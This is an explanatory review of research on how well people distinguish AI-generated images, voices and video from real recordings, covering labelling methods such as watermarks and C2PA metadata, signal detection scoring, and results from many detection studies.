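# How well people can tell synthetic media from real, and what labels accomplish

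## What synthetic media and AI labels are

Synthetic media are images, audio and video generated or materially altered with AI. Examples include a portrait of a person who never lived, a cloned voice on the telephone, and a genuine news photograph in which AI has changed one face. Lawmakers and platforms have responded largely with visible labels, which are notices such as "AI-generated" that a person can see or hear without any tool. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) note in *Labeling AI-generated media online* that California passed a law with disclosure provisions in 2024, and that the European Union's AI Act, which came into force that year, mandates labels for certain synthetic media. The Act's test for a "deep fake" is whether the content would falsely appear authentic to a person. China has also issued labelling rules.

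All of these rules raise the questions of whether people can tell synthetic media from real recordings unaided and whether a label helps when they cannot.

### How software makes pictures, video and voices

Most current image and video generators use a method called diffusion. *Building Generative Image & Video Models at Scale* (Dieleman, 2026), a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, explains the method. Engineers add random noise to existing pictures and train a neural network to predict the clean picture from the noisy one. To make a new picture, the software starts from noise alone and runs the network. The first prediction is blurry because many different pictures could match the same noise, and the network in effect averages them. The software therefore moves only a small distance toward the prediction and runs the network again, often repeating this dozens of times. Each round rules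 out more of the possible pictures until one sharp picture remains. The broad layout of the scene settles early, and the fine texture comes last.

A text prompt steers this process by simple arithmetic. At each step the network makes one prediction without the prompt, *u*, and one with it, *c*, and the software uses

*u* + *s*(*c* − *u*),

where *s* is a number the designers choose. At *s* = 1 the result is just the prompted prediction. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt contributed, which gives better individual pictures and less variety among them. A photograph or short clip can steer the process as well, and that is how a user puts a particular real person into a scene. For video, most modern systems remove the noise from the whole block of frames together. They work on a compressed version, since thirty seconds of high-definition footage runs to several gigabytes of raw pixels.

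King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, divides speech generation into three tasks. Text-to-speech turns typed words into a voice. Voice conversion makes a recording of one speaker sound like another person saying the same words. Speech editing changes, fills in or extends part of an existing recording. Voice cloning is text-to-speech in the voice of a chosen person. In the approach now most common in research, the system needs only a small sample of that person's speech, supplied at the time of use, and no retraining. Many such systems borrow their design from language models, treating the input as context and generating the speech piece by piece as a continuation of it.

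King also explains why synthetic speech has come to sound human. Any sentence can be spoken in many ways, and a system that learns the average of them produces speech that no person would. Newer systems instead pick one version at random from the range they have learned. King, who has worked on speech synthesis for decades, considers most recent progress incremental, but he calls it a step change that synthetic speech is now natural enough that it may deceive listeners.

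The same models can now generate both pictures and voices. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that a model that makes video with sound from a written description can be adapted to speak in a voice taken from a short recording, using one added layer and a fairly short period of further training. Commercial tools are cheap. When Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026) that the model made clips of up to fifteen seconds with lip-synchronised dialogue and cost seven US cents per second at 720p. At that price, a fifteen-second clip costs about a dollar.

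All of this describes full generation, where no camera or microphone recorded the thing shown. In partial editing, someone changes a piece of a real recording. In January 2026 the White House posted a real photograph of an activist that someone had doctored to show her crying (The Intercept, 2026). Most of such a picture is a true record, and the false part may be a small area of the face. There is also no sharp boundary between these edits and routine photo editing. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, the platform's rules for uploaders, exempts background blur, sharpening and colour adjustment, but requires disclosure when AI alters footage of a real event. The definition of synthetic media relies on the word "materially" to make this distinction, and people will disagree about where the line falls.

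### Authenticity and veracity

A social media post typically consists of a picture and a claim. Authenticity means that the picture's source and the way it was made are as presented, while veracity means that the claim is true, however the picture was made. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the trouble with AI labels.

One news event produced examples of every combination within days. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro, and for some hours the public knew of the capture but had almost no pictures of it.

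| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Real picture** | The photograph that President Trump posted of Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima, after his capture | A 2003 photograph of the captured Saddam Hussein, shared as a picture of Maduro |
| **AI picture** | Maduro led from an aircraft by soldiers, shared with the news that US forces had captured him | The mausoleum of Hugo Chávez in ruins, shared as evidence that US forces had bombed it |

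The Iwo Jima photograph comes from CBS News' *Altered and misleading images proliferate on social media after Maduro's capture*, and the Saddam Hussein picture from AFP's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture* (2026). Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien traced both AI pictures in *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026). The mausoleum picture was a partial edit in which someone had added the destruction to a real photograph from 2013. The foundation named after Chávez posted a video of the building intact.

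The examples in the top right-hand cell involved no AI. Trump shared a clip that supposedly showed Venezuelans running through the streets in their underwear for joy, but AFP identified it as a student tradition at the University of California, Los Angeles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien found that a video captioned as that day's crowds in Caracas came from a march the previous November. A perfect AI detector would correctly classify these clips as not AI-generated.

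The AI picture with a true claim is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. US forces had captured Maduro, but CBS News found a video generated from the aircraft picture that someone had posted around 6:30 a.m., about twelve hours before the network reported a person in shackles leaving the real plane. The post was true if readers took it to mean that he was in custody, but false if they took it to show how he left the plane. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, told AFP that such visuals are harder for fact-checkers to expose because they "often approximate reality". Researchers who measure belief have to decide which claim they are asking about, because studies that ask about the news will not always agree with studies that ask about the picture.

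Tal Hagin, a media literacy lecturer whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien interviewed, also described the opposite error, in which people called entirely real videos AI because they did not want them to be true.

### How a label gets onto a post

A platform can learn that a post is synthetic from the uploader, from data attached to the file, or from a detector, and YouTube uses all three.

Uploaders answer a yes-or-no question about AI use when they post, and YouTube may penalise creators who consistently fail to disclose. But *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a 2023 MIT policy brief by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, observes that the people whose use of AI does the most harm are the least likely to declare it. People who want to disclose their use of AI can also fail to do so. In the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues,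 2026), one participant had tried Instagram's disclosure option but could not work out how to use it.

Signed metadata does not rely on uploaders to be honest. Under the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard, the generating tool attaches a cryptographically signed record of how the file was made and who edited it. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot, and some platforms that do not support the standard also remove it. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because the generator embeds it in the image data itself. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Google's version, SynthID, survives screenshots, resizing and compression, and that OpenAI adopted it in May 2026. Watermarks and metadata are both machine-readable, and people normally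 do not see them. They become labels only when a platform reads them and shows a notice, and neither is present in a tool's output if its maker did not include it.

Some detectors look for a known watermark, and others look for statistical traces that generators leave behind. King identifies two basic faults in speech detectors that rely on these traces. They struggle with unfamiliar generators, and all of them will flag some genuine recordings as fake. Image detectors also flag real pictures as fake. The head of one detection company told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all trigger false alarms, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Watermark checks can go wrong too. The Intercept ran the doctored White House photograph through Google's checker repeatedly and got contradictory answers. In October 2026 Full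 Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. Even a correct watermark reading cannot distinguish a wholly generated picture from a real one that somebody altered.

YouTube began applying labels from its internal detection systems in May 2026, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). Creators can usually overturn a label based on detection alone, but not one based on C2PA metadata or the use of YouTube's own AI tools, which suggests that the company trusts detection less.

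Every labelling method misses some synthetic media, so some will always circulate unlabelled. Coverage is the share of the synthetic media people encounter that carries a visible label. When coverage is low, an unlabelled post may be a real recording or a fake that nobody declared or detected.

### What a label is for

Process-based labels describe how content was made, with "AI-generated" as the standard example, while harm-based labels warn that content may mislead or is false. For one of their experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues wrote a process-based label stating that an image "was generated using artificial intelligence", a harm-based label stating that it "could mislead people", and a label combining the two.

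In the table, process-based labels belong on the whole bottom row, including the picture whose claim is true. Harm-based labels belong on the whole right-hand column, including the old photograph of Saddam Hussein. Only the bombed mausoleum would get both. A platform that uses process-based labels to fight falsehood will therefore mark some true posts and miss every false post that uses a real picture.

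The 2023 brief gives three reasons to prefer process-based labels anyway. People may have an interest in knowing where a picture came from. It can be easier and less contentious to establish how something was made than whether it is true. And where attitudes to fact-checkers have split along political lines, viewers may accept a neutral notice about origin more readily than a verdict on accuracy. The brief argues that a process-based label should be neutral in tone and should probably not push a post down in people's feeds, since many labelled posts will be harmless, whereas a platform might reasonably demote posts it has marked as misleading.

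Legislators and platforms hope labels will do several things at once, and they seldom separate them. One aim is to inform people about origin, which researchers can test by checking whether people who see the label get better at telling synthetic items from recordings, regardless of what they believe about the news. Another is to lower belief in falsehoods, which is much of what European legislators had in mind when they cited disinformation and its effects on elections. To test that, researchers must ask about claims, and must include true claims as well as false ones, because a label that made people doubt everything would look like a success in a study of only false posts. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images in their 2025 experiments, so they could measure a drop in false belief but not in true belief. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed participants posts from all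 four cells, with and without labels, so they could measure both.

The last hope is that labels will protect trust in real recordings, so that people still believe a genuine video of a crime or a war. These recordings carry no label, so researchers have to compare how people judge authentic, unlabeled pictures when other items in the feed are labeled with how they judge the same pictures when nothing is labeled. A label could pass the first of these tests and fail this one, for instance by making people suspicious of every picture they see. It could also make them too trusting of unlabeled fakes.

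## How to measure whether people can tell

A label can tell viewers something new only if they cannot already tell that an item is synthetic. To measure how often people can tell, researchers show them a mix of real and synthetic items and ask which are which. The result depends heavily on how they ask, which items they choose and how they score the answers. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed forty studies found in searches up to December 2023, but did not pool the results because the designs and measures varied so much.

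### One item at a time, or two side by side

In the most common design, the participant sees or hears a single item and answers "real" or "AI". *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a large test of this kind. It used 70 real portraits from a public collection of Flickr photographs. Two image generators available in July 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, each described every portrait and recreated it from the description. After four practice trials with feedback, 1,664 adults each judged twenty portraits, half of them real, from the resulting pool of 210. They were right 85% of the time on average.

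In the side-by-side design, the participant sees a real and a synthetic item together and picks the synthetic one. Psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice. A general tendency to suspect fakes doesn't help the participant, because exactly one of the two items is fake on every trial. *TRIG* (2026), a study of how realistic the textures in generated images look, also uses pairs instead of rating scales, because people's use of a scale drifts. It allowed participants to declare a tie, which gives more faithful data when two images are indistinguishable but leaves fewer trials that favour either one. It also included two separate sets of real photographs as a check, since a strong preference for one set over the other would have exposed unreliable or biased judging.

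People tend to detect synthetic media better when they can compare it with a real version. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played real and synthetic voices to 529 people in English or Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time were right 70% of the time. Those who heard the same sentence twice, once from the real speaker and once from the software, picked out the fake 86% of the time. Mai and colleagues call the paired set-up unrealistic, because someone who gets a suspicious phone call will rarely have a genuine recording of the same words. Judging one item at a time is closer to what people do in a social media feed.

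Some studies test what people believe about an event instead of whether they can spot a fake. Somoray and colleagues describe one in their review that asked participants how accurate it was that Kim Kardashian had said she manipulates people online for money. A viewer who knows the celebrity's habits could answer correctly without noticing anything odd about the video. The way researchers count "don't know" answers also affects the results. In another study in the review, 51% of viewers were not deceived by a deepfake of Barack Obama, 16% were deceived and 33% were uncertain. The success rate is 76% if researchers drop the uncertain viewers and 51% if they count them as failures.

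### Scoring the answers

Two rates describe how well people detect AI items. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of AI items that people call AI. The false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the share of real items that they call AI. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. In a test with equal numbers of real and AI items, it is the average of *H* and 1 − *FA*.

Accuracy mixes up two things that signal detection theory separates. The theory supposes that every item gives the viewer an impression of how artificial it seems. AI items give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the viewer sets a threshold and answers "AI" whenever the impression passes it. Two numbers then describe the viewer:

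*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)] / 2

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impression from AI items and the average impression from real ones, in standard deviations. A viewer with a *d′* of 0 cannot tell them apart. In a test with equal numbers of each, a *d′* of 1 allows at most 69% accuracy and a *d′* of 2 at most 84%. Response bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold, which is 0 when midway between the two averages, positive when the viewer leans toward answering "real" and negative when the viewer leans toward answering "AI".

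In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI models judged the same portraits as people, and one comparison shows why both *d′* and *c* are needed. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs AI. Its accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.5% scored by people in their twenties. The model separated the two kinds of portrait far better, with a *d′* of 3.41 against 2.33 for the people, but it was no more accurate because its threshold for calling a portrait AI was too low. Its *c* was −0.97, while the people's was close to 0.

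The distinction also matters when researchers test a remedy, because one that only makes people more suspicious raises the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together and leaves *d′* unchanged. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised *d′* by 0.36, and the change in *c* was small enough to be due to chance.

Sensitivity also allows a fairer comparison of the two designs. From the totals that Mai and colleagues report, listeners who heard single clips had a *d′* of about 1.07. In theory, that sensitivity should give about 78% correct on pairs, because listeners have two clips to judge from. So the format alone accounts for roughly half of the gap between 70% on single clips and 86% on pairs. The rest presumably comes from hearing the same sentence twice, which makes small differences in delivery easier to notice.

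A participant who catches every fake has no finite *d′*, because *z*(100%) is infinite. Kim and colleagues therefore add half an answer to each count, which turns ten hits out of ten into 10.5 out of 11. Studies also differ in whether they treat "AI" as the signal. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 27%, but its positive answer is "authentic", so the figure is the share of manipulated clips that people accepted as real. The review by Somoray and colleagues uses "false negative" in one sense in a table and in the opposite sense in its text.

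### A worked example

Li, Wang and colleagues tested 192 people for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a benchmark published in September 2025. One group judged images of everyday scenes, and the other judged "special scenes" covering war, disasters, politics, public health, religion and work. Half of the images were real and half were AI-generated. A third were original files, a third had been through messaging apps and social platforms two to six times, and a third had been re-digitised, meaning printed or displayed and then scanned or photographed. Participants judged 120 images, studied a few further examples, and then did a second round. The headline figures average over all these conditions and both rounds.

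Participants correctly identified 80.05% of the real everyday images, so their false-alarm rate was 19.95%. They correctly identified 58.29% of the AI images, which is the hit rate. Since *z*(0.5829) is 0.21 and *z*(0.1995) is −0.84, *d′* is 1.05 and *c* is 0.32. The table's values for the special scenes are calculated the same way.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
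| Everyday scenes | 58.29% | 19.95% | 69.17% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Special scenes | 39.64% | 20.60% | 59.52% | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Participants' accuracy was 59.5%, somewhat better than chance, but they recognised only 40% of the AI images of special scenes, so 60% passed as real. The above-chance accuracy came from the real images, most of which participants got right largely because they were inclined to call images real. If they had set their threshold at the midpoint, favouring neither answer, their accuracy would have risen only to about 61%, but the share of AI images passing as real would have dropped from 60% to about 39%. They would also have called many more real images AI. Accuracy barely reflects this change, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about fake war photographs.

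These values of *d′* are approximate because they come from pooled rates. If half of a group called almost everything AI and the other half called almost everything real, pooling would make it look as if nobody could tell the difference, even if each person separated them quite well. Calculating *d′* for each person and then averaging is better, though sometimes the choice makes little difference. For people in their twenties, Kim and colleagues got 2.33 by averaging individuals and 2.41 by pooling.

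The averages also cover very different conditions. In the first round, people who judged original files of special scenes had a *d′* of about 0.9. With images that had been shared online, they judged 23% of the AI images and 21% of the real ones to be AI, a *d′* of about 0.1. With re-digitised images, they judged real images to be AI more often than they did AI images. Most people see news pictures after they have been shared several times, so the result for shared images is probably more relevant to a disclosure rule than the average.

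At the end of the test, Li and colleagues asked participants which way they leaned when they could not decide. "AI" was the answer of 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the special-scenes group, which the researchers took as a sign of a crisis of trust in images. But during the test, the special-scenes group had called only 30% of the images AI when half of them were, a bias toward "real". Both could be true if people seldom felt completely undecided, but the survey question alone would have given the wrong direction for the bias.

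### What an even mix hides

Most of these tests use about as many fakes as real items, and no ordinary feed looks like that. The proportion matters because someone scrolling through a feed wants to know something that neither *H* nor *FA* gives directly: if a picture looks like AI to me, how likely is it to be AI? Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the calculation, which is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of items that are AI, then

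P(AI, given that the viewer calls it AI) = *H*π / [*H*π + *FA*(1 − π)].

Suppose that 5% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and that a viewer judges them at the benchmark's rates for everyday scenes. Out of 1,000 images, 50 are AI-generated, and the viewer calls 29 of them AI. The other 950 are real, and the viewer calls 190 of those AI. Of the 219 images the viewer calls AI, only 29, or about 13%, are AI-generated. In the balanced test, the same rates give a share of 75%. If 1% of the feed is AI-generated, the share is about 3%.

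The 5% share of fakes is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people keep the same threshold outside the laboratory. They may well not, since someone who expects few fakes should be slower to call anything AI. But even if this viewer, with a *d′* of 1.05, became cautious enough to call only 5% of real images AI, only about 23% of the images they called AI would be AI. The stricter threshold would also reduce the share of fakes they caught to about 28%.

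Overall accuracy doesn't show this either. In the feed with 5% AI, the viewer with the everyday-scene rates is right about 79% of the time, which looks better than the 69% in the test, but a person who called everything real would be right 95% of the time.

### Confidence and correctness

Many researchers also ask people how sure they are, partly to see whether more confident people are better at telling real from fake. Kim and Kim asked participants once, after the test, how good they thought they were at detecting AI, and those who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users. Lewis and colleagues, who used a single deepfake of Tom Cruise, found no such relation.

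The other purpose is to compare a person's answers with each other, which requires a confidence rating after every item. This comparison is more useful for someone deciding whether to trust a particular picture. Li and colleagues collected such ratings and found that people were at least somewhat certain of 52% of their answers about original images, 38% about shared images and 23% about re-digitised ones. First-round accuracy was 69% for original images and 55% for each of the degraded kinds. So people did realise that the degraded images were harder, but they were less confident about re-digitised images than shared ones despite being equally accurate on both.

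A stricter standard is calibration, which means, for example, that people are right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment with synthetic faces by Bray and colleagues that found weak calibration. But a person who is 75% sure of every answer and right on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though their confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore also check whether people are more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes.

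Some studies include participants' confidence in the score. Somoray and colleagues describe one in which a participant who was 82% confident and correct received 0.82 for that answer. Under this scoring, someone who is always right but only 60% sure gets an "accuracy" of 60%, so these scores should not be compared directly with ordinary percentages of correct answers.

### Which fakes, and from which generators

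Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, randomly selected real photographs of men and women from a large web collection and used their captions as prompts for the image generator Midjourney. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Across 233 sessions of twenty images, people were right 54% of the time. Pavão acknowledges that this selection biases the test, but defends it by arguing that people who post AI pictures also pick their best attempts. That seems right for testing whether a careful forger can fool people. It does not measure what share of the AI pictures in circulation people would catch, because many users post pictures without taking much care. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so a different choice of images could have produced a very different average.

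Choosing test images at random avoids the bias of hand-picking hard cases, but it can introduce other problems. *Human vs. AI* (2024) drew 120 images at random from a dataset of real photographs and generated counterparts. Its results describe that dataset, which may differ a lot from a social media feed. Each participant saw 20 real and 40 AI images, so a person who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%, which makes 67% a better baseline than 50%.

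Pavão reports 54% accuracy and Kim and Kim report 85%, both for pictures of people made with 2025 generators. Hand-picking probably explains some of the difference, but the studies also used different generators and sources of real photographs, and Kim and Kim gave their participants practice with feedback. Their 85% is far above the near-chance average in a recent meta-analysis. They attribute this partly to their narrow, clean task. They also suggest that people may be learning what AI images look like, but they cannot test this with their data.

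The age of the generators can affect a study's results. Nearly all the video and image studies in the review by Somoray and colleagues used face swaps or lip-syncing, so they provide little evidence about clips that a model generates from scratch. Mixing old and new generators can also distort comparisons within a study. Li and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that people are much worse at spotting AI images in sensitive contexts than in everyday ones. But their everyday AI images included output from the older systems ProGAN, StyleGAN and early versions of Stable Diffusion, while all the sensitive ones came from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. Some of the gap between 58% and 40% may therefore come from the difference in generators, and the study's design cannot separate that from the effect of context.

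Fakes from older generators can still be hard to detect. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used faces from StyleGAN3, which belongs to an older family of generators than today's diffusion models. Ordinary viewers who saw the faces one at a time had a *d′* of about −0.5, which means they called real faces AI more often than they did AI faces. They also did worse than chance when they saw the faces in pairs. A detection rate holds for particular generators at a particular time, and Kim and Kim describe their own result as a time-stamped snapshot.

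### Viewers who know there are fakes

Participants in nearly all of the tests above knew that some items were fake, but people scrolling through a feed usually don't. To study the effect of that knowledge, Lewis and colleagues showed about 1,100 people in the UK short clips of Tom Cruise without warning them about deepfakes. One group saw five genuine clips, and the other saw four genuine clips and a deepfake. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 32.9% of the group that saw the deepfake said yes, compared with 34.1% of the group that saw only genuine clips. Without the group that saw only genuine clips, a reader might have concluded that a third of people noticed the deepfake.

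A third group saw the same clips as the second after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half selected more than one video. This scoring is strict, since someone who spots the fake but also suspects one genuine clip counts as a failure. Still, most people could not single out the fake after a general warning, and the warning may have made them more suspicious of real clips.

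When researchers do not tell people about the fakes, the results depend heavily on the question people are asked afterwards. Among such studies, Somoray and colleagues found detection rates from 0% to 83.5%. The lowest rate comes from a study that asked participants to guess its purpose, and none mentioned manipulated video. The highest comes from one that asked for comments on video quality after showing clumsy face swaps. Studies that asked directly whether an item was fake had average accuracies between about 58% and 75%.

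Participants in a test also look harder than people do at home. Li and colleagues tested people in a quiet room with a 4K screen and no time limit. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds per image, and their quickest answers were close to guesswork. Kim and Kim let people use their own devices, and those on computers scored nearly four points higher than those on phones. For all these reasons, a score from a direct test is a better measure of how well people can tell synthetic media from real when they try than of how well they do it in a feed.

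### "Not significantly above chance"

Gray and colleagues also tested super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. A group of 69 saw real and synthetic faces in pairs and picked out the synthetic one 54% of the time. This was not significantly different from chance (*p* = 0.08), and the researchers concluded that the group was "not reliably distinguishing" the two. But individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 59% for the group's average. The data are equally consistent with guessing and with a modest ability to tell the faces apart.

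Pavão's participants scored almost the same, 53.76%, but the standard error was only one point, so their score was clearly above chance. The two studies used different faces and tasks, so the similar scores do not mean that the two groups had similar ability. The amount and spread of the data mostly explain why only one result is significant. Kim and colleagues correctly say that a non-significant difference between two of their models is "not evidence of equality".

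To show that people are guessing, researchers need to decide in advance what advantage over chance would be too small to matter, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one. A study that reports only "no better than chance", without a confidence interval, may have been too small to detect an advantage.

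## How well people tell real from synthetic images, voices and video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that averages results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It includes only papers that tested people on high-quality fakes, found in searches in June and October 2024. The papers yielded 137 separate results, each expressed as an accuracy, an odds ratio or a *d′*, and 67 of these were accuracies.

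| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| AI-written text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

All five intervals include 50%, so Diel and colleagues could not rule out that the true averages are no better than guessing, but this does not show that people are guessing. The interval for audio also includes 80%, which would make listeners fairly good at spotting fake voices, and eight results are too few to tell which is true. The preprint, *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level". The published version more accurately described it as not significantly above chance.

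The intervals are wide mainly because results vary so much between studies. If the 67 accuracies carry equal weight, an interval 13 points wide implies a standard deviation of roughly 27 points. So people did far better than chance in some studies and far worse in others, and the average of 56% describes few of the studies well.

Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 odds ratios, which averaged 0.64. That converts to a detection rate of 39% (0.64 divided by 1.64), and this time the interval excludes chance. The rate was 45% for audio, 40% for video and 35% for images. People can be right 56% of the time yet detect only 39% of fakes, most likely because the odds ratios reflect answers about fakes alone. People who lean toward answering "real" miss many fakes but get most real items right.

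### Images

Studies of generated faces have produced some of the most pessimistic results. Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that people could not tell generated faces from photographs and rated the generated ones as more trustworthy. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which summarises that work, reports a similar result from 2,203 undergraduates in Florida. Each student rated 200 faces from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, the predecessor of the generator that Gray and colleagues used. The researchers had removed generated faces with visible flaws.

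The students' ratings barely distinguished photographs from generated faces. In a random pair of one photograph and one generated face, the photograph got the higher rating about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The students judged 67% of the photographs and 69% of the generated faces to be real.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,276 participants to classify images, silent video, audio, and video with sound in online surveys that imitated a news feed. The fakes were typical of what publicly available tools could make at the time. Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall and 49.4% on images. They recognised 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of the items with synthetic content. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.09, which means participants had almost no ability to tell the two apart, and their low accuracy was not just the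 result of a badly placed threshold for calling something synthetic.

Participants were least accurate on images of human faces (46.6%) and most accurate on landscapes (54.7%). Cooke and colleagues suggest that people perceive a face as a whole but other objects part by part, which could make them overlook small flaws in a face. *As Good as a Coin Toss* first appeared in March 2024. The journal version, published in October 2025, has the same participants and results, so the fakes are older than its date suggests.

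Accuracy was nearly the same in Pavão's 2025 test of hard cases, which used a much newer generator, Midjourney v7. His 165 participants recognised 56% of the real pictures and 52% of the generated ones. People who played several rounds barely improved. He recruited largely through his personal and professional contacts, and he expects that they know more about AI than most people, so the general public might do even worse.

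Kim and Kim reported 85% accuracy on portraits, using data collected between August 2025 and January 2026. Their participants found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to detect than Imagen 3's. Phone users caught 80% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88% of the Imagen 3 ones, while computer users caught 83% and 92%. Both groups also took longer to judge the ChatGPT-4o portraits. Phone users who said they had relied on skin and surface texture scored about four points higher than comparable people who had not.

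Nearly all of this research concerns pictures of people. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (*Can You Trust What You See?*, 2026) instead tested the kinds of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and had a language model write a prompt from each. They then made one image per prompt with each of six image generators, without choosing among attempts. The 136 volunteers judged twenty images each, half of them real, and were right 64.8% of the time. Their accuracy depended heavily on the generator.

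| Generator | Share of its images that people called synthetic |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% |

Participants in Tan and colleagues' study probably did better than guessing even on the hardest generator, though their ability was weak. They called 48.5% of its images synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the real photographs, a *d′* of about 0.33. Tan and colleagues describe the results for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance, but they use 50% as the benchmark. The right benchmark is about 36%, because people with no ability would call fakes synthetic as often as they call real photographs synthetic.

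False alarms also varied with the subject of the photograph. Participants called 51% of the genuine photographs of receipts synthetic, but only 31% of those of damaged electronics. They missed 29% of the synthetic receipts and 43% of the synthetic electronics, so they seem to have been more suspicious of receipts in general.

Looking for a few more seconds probably helps, but beyond that a long delay is mostly a sign that the person is stuck. Pavão found that accuracy rose with time, in a study where participants took about seven seconds per picture on average. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell with time, from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest. But their participants took longer. Even the fastest fifth of answers had a median of twelve seconds, and the slowest fifth took about two minutes.

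### Voices

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports that earlier studies of synthetic voices found accuracies between 70% and 80%, but that none of them used leading commercial cloning software. Barrington and colleagues used ElevenLabs, which was also used to make the January 2024 robocall in which a copy of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers, using two recorded clips from each, and ran two experiments with different listeners.

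In the first experiment, 304 people heard two clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking. The instructions did not mention AI. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, and for 83% of pairs of a real clip and a clone of that speaker's voice. The median was 11% for pairs of different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything. They accepted clones less consistently than real pairs, as 59% of listeners answered "same" for every real pair but only 27% did so for every clone.

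In the second experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated, after listening to two examples of each. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, a *d′* of about 0.73. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones. The fake Biden call lasted 40 seconds, which should have made it easier to spot, but the people who answered it had not just heard examples of fake voices and were not expecting a fake.

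In the first experiment, listeners who were not thinking about AI accepted a cloned voice as the real person's about four times in five. A fraudster who imitates a relative or a boss needs listeners to make this mistake. In the second experiment, people correctly judged whether a voice was real or fake less than two-thirds of the time, even when asked to listen for fakes. A label on a recording, or a warning before it, would address this second question.

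Some researchers have found that people judge generated faces to be human more often than real ones, an effect called hyperrealism. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested for the same effect in voice clones and in synthetic voices not modeled on a particular person, and did not find it. Queen Mary University of London's press article about the study, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, reported that the clones sounded as realistic as human recordings. The headline goes too far if it means that nobody can tell the two apart, since listeners in the second ElevenLabs experiment did so at slightly better than chance.

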